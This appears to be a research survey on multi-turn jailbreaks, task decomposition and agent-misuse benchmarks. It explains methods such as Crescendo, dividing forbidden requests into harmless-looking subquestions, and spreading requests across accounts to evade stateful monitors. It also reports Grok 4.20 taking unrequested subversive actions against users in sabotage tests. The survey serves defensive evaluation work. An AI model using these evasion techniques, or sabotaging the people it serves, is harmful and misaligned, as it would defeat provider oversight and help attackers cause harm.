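*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, September 2026) at first appears to find the opposite. Husieva and Alvarez compared harmful and harmless conversations on three open-weight models, using Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks. Harmful conversations became easier to tell apart from harmless ones as they went on. The researchers conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's internal signal of harm.

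Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's answer with a classifier trained on single-turn exchanges, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message and got their clearest results from a measure of harm derived from multi-turn conversations. Activations could therefore carry a strong sign of harm that a single-turn defence misses.

Husieva and Alvarez also found that the direction separating harmful from harmless conversations had little in common with the direction separating failed from successful attacks, which they used as a stand-in for refusal. A model may detect harm without refusing, much as Kwon found with prefilling. But Husieva and Alvarez did not test whether altering the activations changed the model's behaviour, so they cannot establish causation. They also note that later messages may be easier to classify because they state the harmful aim more openly.

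### The conversation or the extra tries

Crescendo's 98% success rate on GPT-4 came from up to 100 answers per request, and a single-turn attack might do just as well with that many tries.

The original results partly support this objection. Many-shot jailbreaking sends one prompt per run, so ten runs presumably gave it ten answers, the maximum for one Crescendo run. With those ten answers, many-shot succeeded on 86% of the GPT-4 requests, while the average Crescendo run succeeded on 56.2%. On Gemini Pro, the figures were 88% and 82.6%. In another test, with 100 HarmBench requests on GPT-4, they were 70% and 63.2%. Crescendo's lead disappears in all three cases once the number of answers is roughly equal. However, the number of answers doesn't fully measure the resources either attack uses, because Crescendo runs can stop early and each many-shot prompt contained about 100 examples.

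The objection is weaker for PAIR. If its default settings were those in the original paper, each run could send up to 90 queries, far more than a Crescendo run.

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of budgets directly by splitting five multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts. The parts are the overall strategy, the method of writing each message, the repair of failed messages, the rules for retrying or restarting, and the judge. They first ran each attack on 159 HarmBench requests with its original settings and up to 50 messages. They then limited every attack to ten messages and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Finally, they counted only successes on which three judges agreed.

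| Attack | GPT-5, up to 50 messages | GPT-5, up to 10 messages | GPT-5, 10 messages and three judges | GPT-4o, 10 messages and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% | 67.3% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% | 17.6% |

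Crescendo's results hardly changed under the tighter budget, while ActorBreaker lost more than half of its successes. Requiring all three judges to agree affected some attacks even more, cutting Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-5 from 65.4% to 7.6%. The GPT-5 figures may also reflect OpenAI's safeguards around the model, which is no longer the company's latest.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced Crescendo's parts one at a time. Changing how it writes messages lowered the success rate most, while changing its repair and retry rules had more moderate effects. Crescendo and XTeaming, the two strongest attacks under the strict conditions, both write each message after reading the target's latest answer, while the other three plan their messages in advance. This suggests that adapting to the target's answers helps, although the attacks also differ in other ways.

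*MT-JailBench* still doesn't settle the objection because it compares multi-turn attacks only with each other. Even the tight budget allows ten messages, and Crescendo succeeded on more requests when the researchers repeated the whole attack. A direct test would give Crescendo and a single-turn attack the same attacker model, judge and number of answers from the target model.

The conversation's text may also matter more than its division into turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted whole Crescendo conversations, including the model's earlier answers, into a single user message. The attack generally still worked, and the activations were nearly the same as in the original conversations. An attacker would still need to get or write those answers first, so this isn't a practical shortcut. *M2S* (2025) also studies converting multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, partly because human multi-turn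 attacks take a lot of expert time.

Testers can check whether the conversation helped an attack succeed by resending its last message several times without the history. If that message refers to earlier answers, they should replace each reference with a plain description of what it refers to. If the model refuses the standalone message, the history probably influenced its original answer.

### Defences that read the whole conversation

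Adding safety reminders to every message gives limited protection against Crescendo. When Russinovich and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, the reminders reduced the attack's success on the harder tasks but made little difference on several others. Allowing the attack more rounds and backtracks restored some of its lost success.

A safeguard classifier can instead read all the messages so far. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports error rates for one detector on recorded conversations. When the detector read only the current user message, it missed 6.3% of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 51.2% of harmless ones. When it read all the user's messages so far, it missed 4.2% and wrongly flagged 22.0%. Both false alarm rates are high partly because a false alarm in any turn counts against the whole conversation.

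Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. Their detector, built at the security company Zscaler, first turns each message into a short numerical summary. A second network processes the summaries in order and can refer back to individual words for more detail. This takes much less computation than comparing every word in the conversation with every other.

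The detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks in a test set of 5,856 jailbreak conversations and 8,182 safe ones. Of the conversations it flagged, 95.9% were jailbreaks, which means it wrongly flagged about 2.8% of the safe ones. Attacks are much rarer in real use than in this test set. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would catch about 920 attacks per million conversations and wrongly flag about 28,000 harmless ones, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. A company could use these flags to trigger a closer check, but blocking every flagged conversation would affect many ordinary users.

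False alarm rates also depend on where the developers set the threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested three detectors on about 1,000 ordinary conversations, after setting each to catch 90% of attacks on a separate benchmark. Two raised no false alarms. The third flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of the conversations, depending on which version of the benchmark was used to set its threshold. The researchers had removed conversations containing known unsafe keywords, so real traffic would probably produce more false alarms.

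Some researchers try to detect an attack from the way a conversation moves between topics, before any harmful text appears. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) trained classifiers on 7,525 automated Crescendo conversations to predict which attacks would succeed. The classifiers ranked a random successful attack above a random failed one 99% of the time, but almost entirely because successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. Using only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least six, the figure fell to 65–70%. Since every conversation in the test was an attack, these results don't show how often the method would flag ordinary users.

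A detector test therefore needs harmless conversations about as long as the attacks. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) uses this design, comparing the 537 human jailbreaks collected by Li and colleagues with 2,000 real chatbot conversations that have a matching spread of lengths.

If these detectors read only the current version of a conversation, they won't see the refused messages that the attacker deleted by backtracking, although the provider may still have them in its logs. If an attacker sends related requests in separate sessions, as in task decomposition, no single conversation contains the whole attack.

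## Task decomposition: splitting a request into harmless-looking parts

In task decomposition, the attacker assembles the forbidden content elsewhere from the target model's harmless-looking answers. The target never has to write that content itself, as it would in a successful Crescendo conversation.

### Dividing, asking and recombining

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, automated the procedure with an attacker model, which does everything except answer the subquestions. It has three stages:

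1. The attacker model divides the original question into several subquestions, each of which makes sense on its own.
2. The software sends each subquestion to the target model separately, and the attacker model adds the useful part of each answer to its notes.
3. The attacker model uses the notes to answer the original question.

The first two stages can repeat, so later subquestions can build on earlier answers.

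Suppose the attacker model has a description of the bakery's anniversary cake as a layered almond cake, but not the recipe. It uses three separate chats to find out how to keep an almond sponge moist, which filling holds up under heavy layers and which icing goes with almonds. It then requests quantities in a second round. The chatbot answers each question as it would for any customer, and the attacker model combines the answers into a full recipe.

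That recipe matches the anniversary cake only if the bakery's secret influences the chatbot's general advice. If the chatbot gives textbook advice instead, the attacker gets a good almond cake, but not the bakery's. An attacker with a harmful aim may not care which version they get, as long as it works.

### Why the model has nothing to refuse

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a decomposition attack as one whose subtasks together achieve a harmful goal that no subtask achieves alone. If a bakery forbids its chatbot to give out the anniversary cake recipe, an attacker can still ask for advice on almond sponge. That question doesn't break the rule, so the attacker has no refusal to override. Training the chatbot to refuse more firmly wouldn't help unless it also began to refuse ordinary baking questions.

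Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the target to produce a forbidden output, so each answer either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to work out forbidden information from the target's answers, even if each answer is acceptable on its own. Someone using PAIR or Crescendo is a security adversary, and a filter that checks the target's answers may stop them. The same filter would not stop an inferential adversary who needs only acceptable answers.

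Glukhov's team and Jones's team both separate decomposition from jailbreaking. Jones's team adds that the risk would remain even if nobody could jailbreak the target model.

Attackers still meet refusals, because an attacker model often writes subquestions that look harmful. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the subquestions in the paper's tests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. Testers should record this share along with the final success rate, because a low success rate may mean either that the target refused most of the subquestions or that the attacker model couldn't combine the answers.

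### Combining a model that refuses with one that doesn't

Jones and colleagues observed that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A highly capable model will do the difficult part, and a weaker open-weight model that rarely refuses can do the rest.

In manual task decomposition, a person decides in advance how to divide the task. In one experiment, a Claude 3 model wrote secure code and a weaker model added a deliberate security flaw. In another, one model made an ordinary picture and a second model edited it to make it explicit.

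Jones and colleagues automated the method for tasks that people find hard to divide. The weak model writes three harmless tasks related to the original one, the capable model solves them, and the weak model uses those solutions as worked examples when it attempts the original task. They tested this on hacking scripts and on tweets meant to turn particular users against a politician.

The table shows some of their 2024 results. The capable model is Claude 3 Opus for the text tasks and DALL-E 3 for the image tasks.

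| Task | Weak model | Weak model alone | Weak model doing every stage | Capable model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Code with a planted flaw | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 30.0% |
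| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

Dividing the task didn't help when the weak model did every stage, so the gains came from the capable model's answers. For planted flaws, the gain was about 40 percentage points with Llama 2 70B but only six with Mixtral, and a six-point gain on 300 examples could be due to chance.

GPT-4 judged the text results, and Jones and colleagues labelled the images themselves without knowing which method produced each one. The tweet experiment is the weakest evidence because GPT-4 also simulated the users. The researchers did not try strong jailbreaks on the capable models, so their results don't show that combining models works better than jailbreaking a capable model alone.

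The tasks are also outdated. According to Brown and colleagues, later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the examples that Jones and colleagues published, so an attacker would not need to split those requests to get answers from these models.

### How much the answers leak

If every answer is acceptable, a judge that checks answers one at a time will report a success rate of zero. Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how much the answers together help the attacker reach the forbidden conclusion. They compare the probability that the attacker model gives to the correct answer before and after it questions the target:

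leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) ÷ p(before))

Suppose the attacker has narrowed the anniversary cake down to four possible recipes and considers them equally likely, so p(before) is 0.25. If the chatbot's answers raise the probability of the correct recipe to 0.85, the leakage is 0.85 × log(3.4), or about 1.04 with natural logarithms. If they raise it only to 0.40, the leakage is about 0.19.

Multiplying by p(after) gives little weight to gains that leave the attacker almost certainly wrong. Rises from 0.1% to 0.9% and from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the formula assigns 100 times as much leakage to the second.

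Glukhov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public proxy for dangerous knowledge. They chose biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, and also used it to filter the target's inputs and outputs. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 on the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for an adapted version of PAIR. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.59 and 0.28. Decomposition also leaked more on chemistry, although the difference with Mistral could easily be due to chance. The filter flagged PAIR three to seven times as often as decomposition.

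This comparison depends heavily on the filter. PAIR had to get the forbidden question past Llama Guard, while the decomposition attack didn't include it. Brown and colleagues found that without a filter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions when asked directly. They also found that dividing WMDP questions made the final answers less accurate than asking GPT-4.1 directly, so decomposition is useful to an attacker only when something blocks the direct request.

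A provider could try to cap the total leakage. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, if the answers don't depend on each other in certain ways, the total over k questions is at most k times the limit for one question. To keep the total below 0.5 over ten questions, each answer can leak at most 0.05 on average. Their example of a defence meets the limit by sometimes returning an empty reply. It gives the real answer with probability:

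t = min(1, limit per question ÷ largest possible leakage from one question)

If the most revealing baking question could leak 0.5, t is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1. The chatbot would then answer one question in ten, and customers with innocent questions would lose 90% of its usefulness. Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that other defences with the same guarantee can remain very useful only to people whose questions have little to do with the forbidden subject, or when the defence's answers steer attackers towards acceptable conclusions.

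The proof shows that guaranteed protection makes answers less useful, but it doesn't provide a practical defence. A provider would have to specify the forbidden questions and what attackers might already believe about the answers. The calculation also assumes that the provider treats each request separately. If the provider could link one person's requests, it could answer most customers normally and intervene only when its combined answers to one person began to reveal forbidden information.

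### Why the attacker's own model must fail the test

If the attacker model already knows the anniversary cake recipe, it can write the recipe at the end however the chatbot answers. The test would then report a leak that never happened. Brown and colleagues avoid this by measuring uplift, the extra success that the attacker gets from the target:

uplift = success rate with the target's help − success rate of the attacker's own model

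Many existing request sets are too easy for studying task decomposition. On HarmBench's questions about cybercrime and about chemical and biological harm, most of the models tested, including relatively weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak template.

Brown and colleagues therefore built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful, then kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused to answer, and weaker open-weight models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions. The benchmark uses the agreed answer in place of an expert's, so any mistake the capable models share is scored as correct.

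In this attack, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, splits the question into subquestions, the stronger target model answers them, and Qwen chooses the final answer. The attack could call the target up to 12 times per question. The improved version in the table uses more subquestions and a copy of Qwen that the researchers had trained to split harmless exam questions.

| Target model | Direct question | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
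|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% | 50.6% |

Comparing these rates with those for asking directly overstates how useful the attack is. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so GPT-5's 1.3% is far below the 25% an attacker would get by guessing among four options. When Qwen did all three stages itself, it scored between 28% and 33%. Over that baseline, the improved attack gained about 20 percentage points from GPT-5, compared with 49 over asking directly. It gained about 44 points over the Qwen baseline from GPT-4o, which refused less.

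A more capable attacker model often gains less from the target's help. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, while Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without it. The benchmark's design partly explains the Qwen3 result, because a Qwen3 model was among those that had to agree on the answers. Open-weight models have also improved since 2025, so anyone who reuses BSD should first check that their own attacker model still fails the questions.

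The benefit also varies by subject. It was more modest on a smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the target models refused fewer of the direct questions.

### Defences that remember earlier requests

A safeguard classifier that checks one request at a time has little evidence that a subquestion belongs to a harmful task. Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard could separate subquestions derived from BSD from those derived from ordinary WMDP questions. It ranked a random harmful subquestion above a random harmless one 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For jailbreak prompts, the figure was 71%. Training Llama Guard on examples of both attacks raised the figures to 76% for subquestions and 89% for jailbreak prompts.

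A stateful defence keeps evidence from earlier requests. The simplest kind rereads only a user's most recent messages, so it can miss the important ones if enough harmless messages follow them. Brown and colleagues instead store up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a user's whole history. A language model then reads them together and decides whether the user is attempting something harmful.

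The ranking figure rose from 71% to 86% when Llama 3 70B made that decision. But false alarms remained a serious problem, because only 13% to 19% of the defence's flags were correct when the researchers set it to catch 90% of harmful users.

In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lighter approach, the sequential monitor. For each new request, a prompted model reads all the requests so far and estimates whether they are leading towards a harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues retested the prompts for this monitor on conversations built from 582 harmful and 583 harmless task sequences, most with about seven subtasks. They also tested their own monitors. The table shows results with Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, as the monitor.

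| Monitor | Attacks caught | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the assistant's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Yueh-Han and colleagues, basic prompt | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| Yueh-Han and colleagues, prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 94.9% | 26.1% |
| Reads everything so far and judges the assistant's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Picks out relevant passages, then scores them | 93.2% | 49.5% |

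The monitor caught about 94% of attacks when it read the earlier messages, up from 78% when it didn't. All these figures come from tests in which the monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. Attacks are rare on a public service, so nearly all its flags there would be wrong.

The last column counts a flag only if it comes between the assistant's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each column separately, so a provider might not get both results with a single threshold. Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag still stops an attack, so the low figures matter most to a provider whose reviewers need evidence of harm before they act. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, only one came before any harmful content had appeared.

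In one test, monitors that judged the assistant's actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations on most models even when the assistant refused at what would have been its first harmful step. A provider looking for attempted attacks might want those flags, but automatic blocking would interrupt people whose requests the assistant had already declined.

These tests used fixed conversations, mostly written by Gemma 4. Pramod and colleagues caution that the results don't measure how well a monitor resists deliberate evasion.

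### Attacks spread across accounts and providers

A sequential monitor can connect the parts of an attack only if it receives all of them. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested an ordinary monitor on simulated hacking tasks. It caught nearly every attack that took place in a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across separate accounts.

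Their alternative looks for related requests across all accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The software then converts the request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups it with similar requests. When a request looks suspicious enough, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together and decides whether to allow the latest one. This second check is rare, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

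When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one, this monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and refused something in 2% to 3% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false alarm rate. At 100 to one, this monitor caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%, with false alarms in about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may already have completed some of the work. The monitor's advantage also shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and harmful conversations are probably much rarer in real traffic than in the test. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues conclude that their monitor helps with distributed attacks but does not solve the problem.

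Defences that track individual users also need to recognise the same person under different accounts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues note that opening new accounts takes an attacker time and may require new payment details, and that switching between accounts can itself look unusual. They suggest that providers could make using multiple accounts harder with stronger identity checks, though honest users would have to go through them too. Linking accounts can work in practice, and Anthropic connected separate sessions when it uncovered an espionage campaign in 2025.

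If an attacker uses several providers, no single provider receives all the requests. The attacker can also divide the task and combine the answers on a private computer, where no provider can monitor either step. Providers could share information about suspicious requests, but that would give more organisations access to customers' conversations.

Privacy is already a concern within one company. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism, and a stateful one has to keep and compare messages from many people who have done nothing wrong. A longer history provides more evidence against an attacker, but it also creates more chances that an ordinary customer will be mistaken for one. Someone who asks the bakery's chatbot about almond sponge on Monday and icing on Thursday may just be planning a cake.

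Test reports should state how many accounts and providers the testers used, because a monitor that catches every attack from one account may miss the same subtasks when they are spread across ten.

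## Testing agents that act through tools

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a database. When the model writes a tool call, software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to decide what to do next. An agent can therefore take a harmful action itself, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

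Suppose the bakery lets its chatbot read the recipe folder and send email, but forbids it to send the anniversary cake recipe to anyone outside the company. A tester persuades it to agree to email the recipe to an outsider. The agent might still attach the wrong file, invent an address or give up after an error, and the recipe would stay secret. The jailbreak succeeds only if the agent can still complete the task afterwards.

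The timing of a refusal also matters. A chatbot that stops halfway through a bakery's secret recipe has already revealed the first half, but an agent that finds the recipe and then declines to email it has not sent any of it outside the bakery. Testers therefore have to check which actions the agent completed, and they need a simulated environment so that a successful attack harms nobody.

### How AgentHarm scores actions

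*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 110 openly malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task has four versions, with or without full details and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440. The researchers keep 30% of these private so that developers can't train on them.

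The synthetic tools are short programs that imitate services such as a search engine or an email account and return prepared results without affecting anything outside the test. Each task needs two to eight tools, often in a fixed order because one call supplies information for the next.

Every task has its own checklist. For the bakery, the checks might be whether the agent opened the right file, looked up the contact before writing, used the correct address and included the recipe in the message. Fixed rules can check the first three using the record of tool calls. Only the last needs a judge model, and only for one narrow question about the email. If the checks count equally and the agent passes three of the four, its harm score is 0.75.

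Grading with a checklist avoids asking a judge for a verdict on the whole run, a kind of verdict on which judges of chatbot answers often disagree. But a checklist can miss a valid route to the goal that its author didn't foresee, and the checks work only with the benchmark's own tools.

A separate judge checks all the agent's messages for refusals, because an agent may refuse after several tool calls. A refusal at any point marks the whole task as refused, according to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark. Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote a harmless version of each task on the same topic. Agents almost never refuse the harmless versions, so the scores on them show how well an agent can use the tools when it doesn't refuse.

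### The original results

The table gives some of the 2024 results on the public test set. The attack is a single fixed jailbreak template, which the researchers adapted from one for chatbots and tried once per task. The last two columns show how well the agent did when it didn't refuse, first on harmful tasks with the template and then on harmless tasks.

| Model | Harm score, no attack | Harm score, template | Refused, no attack | Refused, template | Harmful tasks not refused, template | Harmless tasks |
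|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 68.8% | 22.0% | 2.3% | 69.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 6.6% | 83.7% | 90.5% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 4.3% | 91.2% | 92.0% | 41.5% | 38.6% |

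Mistral Large 2 carried out most of the tasks without any attack, so the jailbreak template made almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most direct requests, and the template raised its harm score fivefold. Claude 3 Haiku refused more often with the template than without it.

A low harm score can reflect poor ability as well as good safety training. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 38.6% on the harmless tasks, partly because the Llama models often wrote tool calls in the wrong format. Even if it had never refused, its harm score would probably have been around 40%.

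Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that jailbroken agents keep their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well on harmful tasks under attack as on harmless ones, which supports this conclusion, but GPT-4o mini did ten percentage points worse on the harmful tasks. The comparison is inexact because the harmful and harmless tasks differ and an agent may refuse the harder tasks more often. The benchmark tests basic tool use, so it could miss the kind of loss in ability that Nikolić and colleagues found when they gave jailbroken chatbots difficult mathematics.

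Repeated attempts also raised scores here. With random sampling and five attempts per task, keeping the best score raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result from an average of 65.1% to 79.7%, and Mistral Large 2's from 67.4% to 90.8%.

The researchers tested a simple defence, which was to begin the system prompt with an instruction to refuse malicious requests. GPT-4o's harm score with the template fell from 72.7% to 9.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.7% to 29.4%, but Mistral Large 2's barely changed. The researchers had not tuned the template against this instruction, so an attacker who did might reverse some of the reduction.

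### Refusals that come too late

Some APIs let a developer force the model to call a tool. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this as an attack because it can work like a prefill. The response then begins with a tool call, which suggests that the model has already started to comply with the request.

Forcing tool calls hardly changed how often Claude 3 Opus refused (85.2% without it and 84.5% with it), yet the model's harm score doubled from 14.4% to 29.5%. The overall score combines the refused and unrefused tasks:

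harm score = share not refused × average score on those + share refused × average score on those

With forced calls, Claude 3 Opus averaged 84.0% on the 15.5% of tasks it didn't refuse, which contributes 13 points to its overall score. The other 16.5 points must come from tasks marked as refused. The average score on those tasks was therefore about 20%, up from about 4% without forced calls, probably because the agent made some of the required calls before refusing. Refusal rates alone would not show this change.

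An agent can earn the extra points without doing more harm. In the bakery task, opening the recipe file would earn credit even if the agent then refused to send it. A tester should therefore also report how often the agent completed the harmful action.

The reason for a refusal also matters, because an agent that declines only for lack of tools may comply once it has them. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these refusals from those that cite harm. Refusals based only on missing tools were rare for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which cited only harm in 98.7% of its answers to AgentHarm prompts in one condition and 93.5% in another.

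### Agents compared with chatbots

Safety training for conversation may not carry over fully to tool use. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of their agent tasks as similar requests that needed only a written answer. Without an attack, GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the written requests and 50.0% of the agent tasks. With the attack template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% and 29.5%, respectively, while Claude 3 Haiku refused a larger share of the agent tasks than of the written requests. The researchers report using 76 tasks, but all the published rates fit a sample of 44, in which a gap of seven points is only three tasks.

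A newer model shows a similar gap. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm without any jailbreak, compared with about 0% on xAI's own harmful chat requests and 1% when xAI added jailbreaks to the user's message. The chat and agent requests are different, so tool use may not explain the whole gap. xAI doesn't say whether the 30% is an average harm score or the share of tasks the agent attempted, which makes it hard to compare with the 2024 results.

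In a separate automated audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of agent scenarios, and in 32% when the system prompt encouraged it. For the earlier Grok 4.1, the figures were 24% and 20%. xAI attributes the new model's higher rate under such prompts to the fact that it follows system prompts more closely. A tester who controls only the user's messages would miss this weakness.

Two other results for Grok 4.20 are easy to confuse with jailbreak results. Its 33% attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark measures prompt injection. xAI also recorded unrequested subversive actions against the user in 14% of scenarios designed to test for sabotage. Incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded their authorised scope without a jailbreak are likewise not evidence of how well a model resists one, because nobody was trying to misuse the agents.

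### DecompBench: whole tasks and divided tasks

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, which tests agents against task decomposition. It has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, and nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. The agent uses working copies of real software, including a database, a file store and a code-hosting service, rather than synthetic tools. The researchers reset the software before each task.

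The test requests came from 101 hand-written templates, each a diagram of steps in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Software filled in the steps with specific operations, and GPT-4o turned each completed diagram into a request that describes only the final goal. GPT-4o then divided each request into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

The agent receives each subtask in a new conversation, with no memory of the earlier ones, but its changes to files and databases remain. In the bakery, the agent might copy the recipe into a shared folder in one conversation and give a supplier access to that folder in another. The attacker doesn't have to combine answers, as they would with a chatbot, because the changes add up in the bakery's systems.

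To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers showed all 1,522 of them, one at a time, to three safeguard classifiers that had not helped write them. The classifiers labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% as benign on average. On a sample of 150, a person agreed with the classifiers 94.7% to 98.7% of the time. If each subtask had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, about one task in six would still contain at least one flagged subtask.

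A step in DecompBench can look harmless and still be harmful, because GPT-4o had instructions to disguise harmful steps as routine work as well as to separate them. The benchmark therefore measures division and concealment together.

An attack counts as a success only if the final state passes every check for that task. Fixed rules decide about three-quarters of the checks, and GPT-4o helps judge the rest. A task split into subtasks counts as refused if the agent refuses any of them.

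| Agent | Whole task refused | Whole task completed | Divided task refused | Divided task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

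Dividing the tasks sharply reduced refusals for every agent. The rise in completed tasks is harder to interpret, because dividing a task gives the agent a plan as well as hiding the purpose. GPT-5-mini refused about 88% of the whole tasks and completed none of the rest. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks, yet dividing them still doubled its success rate. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from the steps being easier. Running harmless tasks both whole and divided would show how much.

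GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. They refused more often, but refusals account for only 32% and 26% of their failures, respectively. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the other failures to a lack of capability and, after reading the records, blame overthinking. Their method counts every failure without an explicit refusal as a capability failure, so it would also include an agent that quietly did a harmless version of the task. Andriushchenko and colleagues had seen GPT-4o do something similar, writing a respectful message when the task called for an insulting one.

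Claude Opus 5 passed 13.7% of the individual checks on whole tasks, even though it refused 96.4% of those tasks. Either it did some of the work before refusing, or some checks pass even if the agent does nothing. A tester can find out which by running the checks on an environment that no agent has touched.

Kothamasu and colleagues also checked whether a weak model without refusal training could do the tasks alone. Their version of Llama 3.1 8B attempted every whole task and completed none. This is a low baseline, since Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download, completed 15.7% of the whole tasks. A tester should repeat the check with the strongest unrestricted model that an attacker could run.

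### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

One case suggests that dividing tasks can work outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

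The attackers' software divided the operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Claude carried them out without the wider context. The attackers also misled Claude about who they were and why they wanted the work done. The case combines decomposition with a false pretext, and Anthropic gives no refusal counts that would show how much each contributed.

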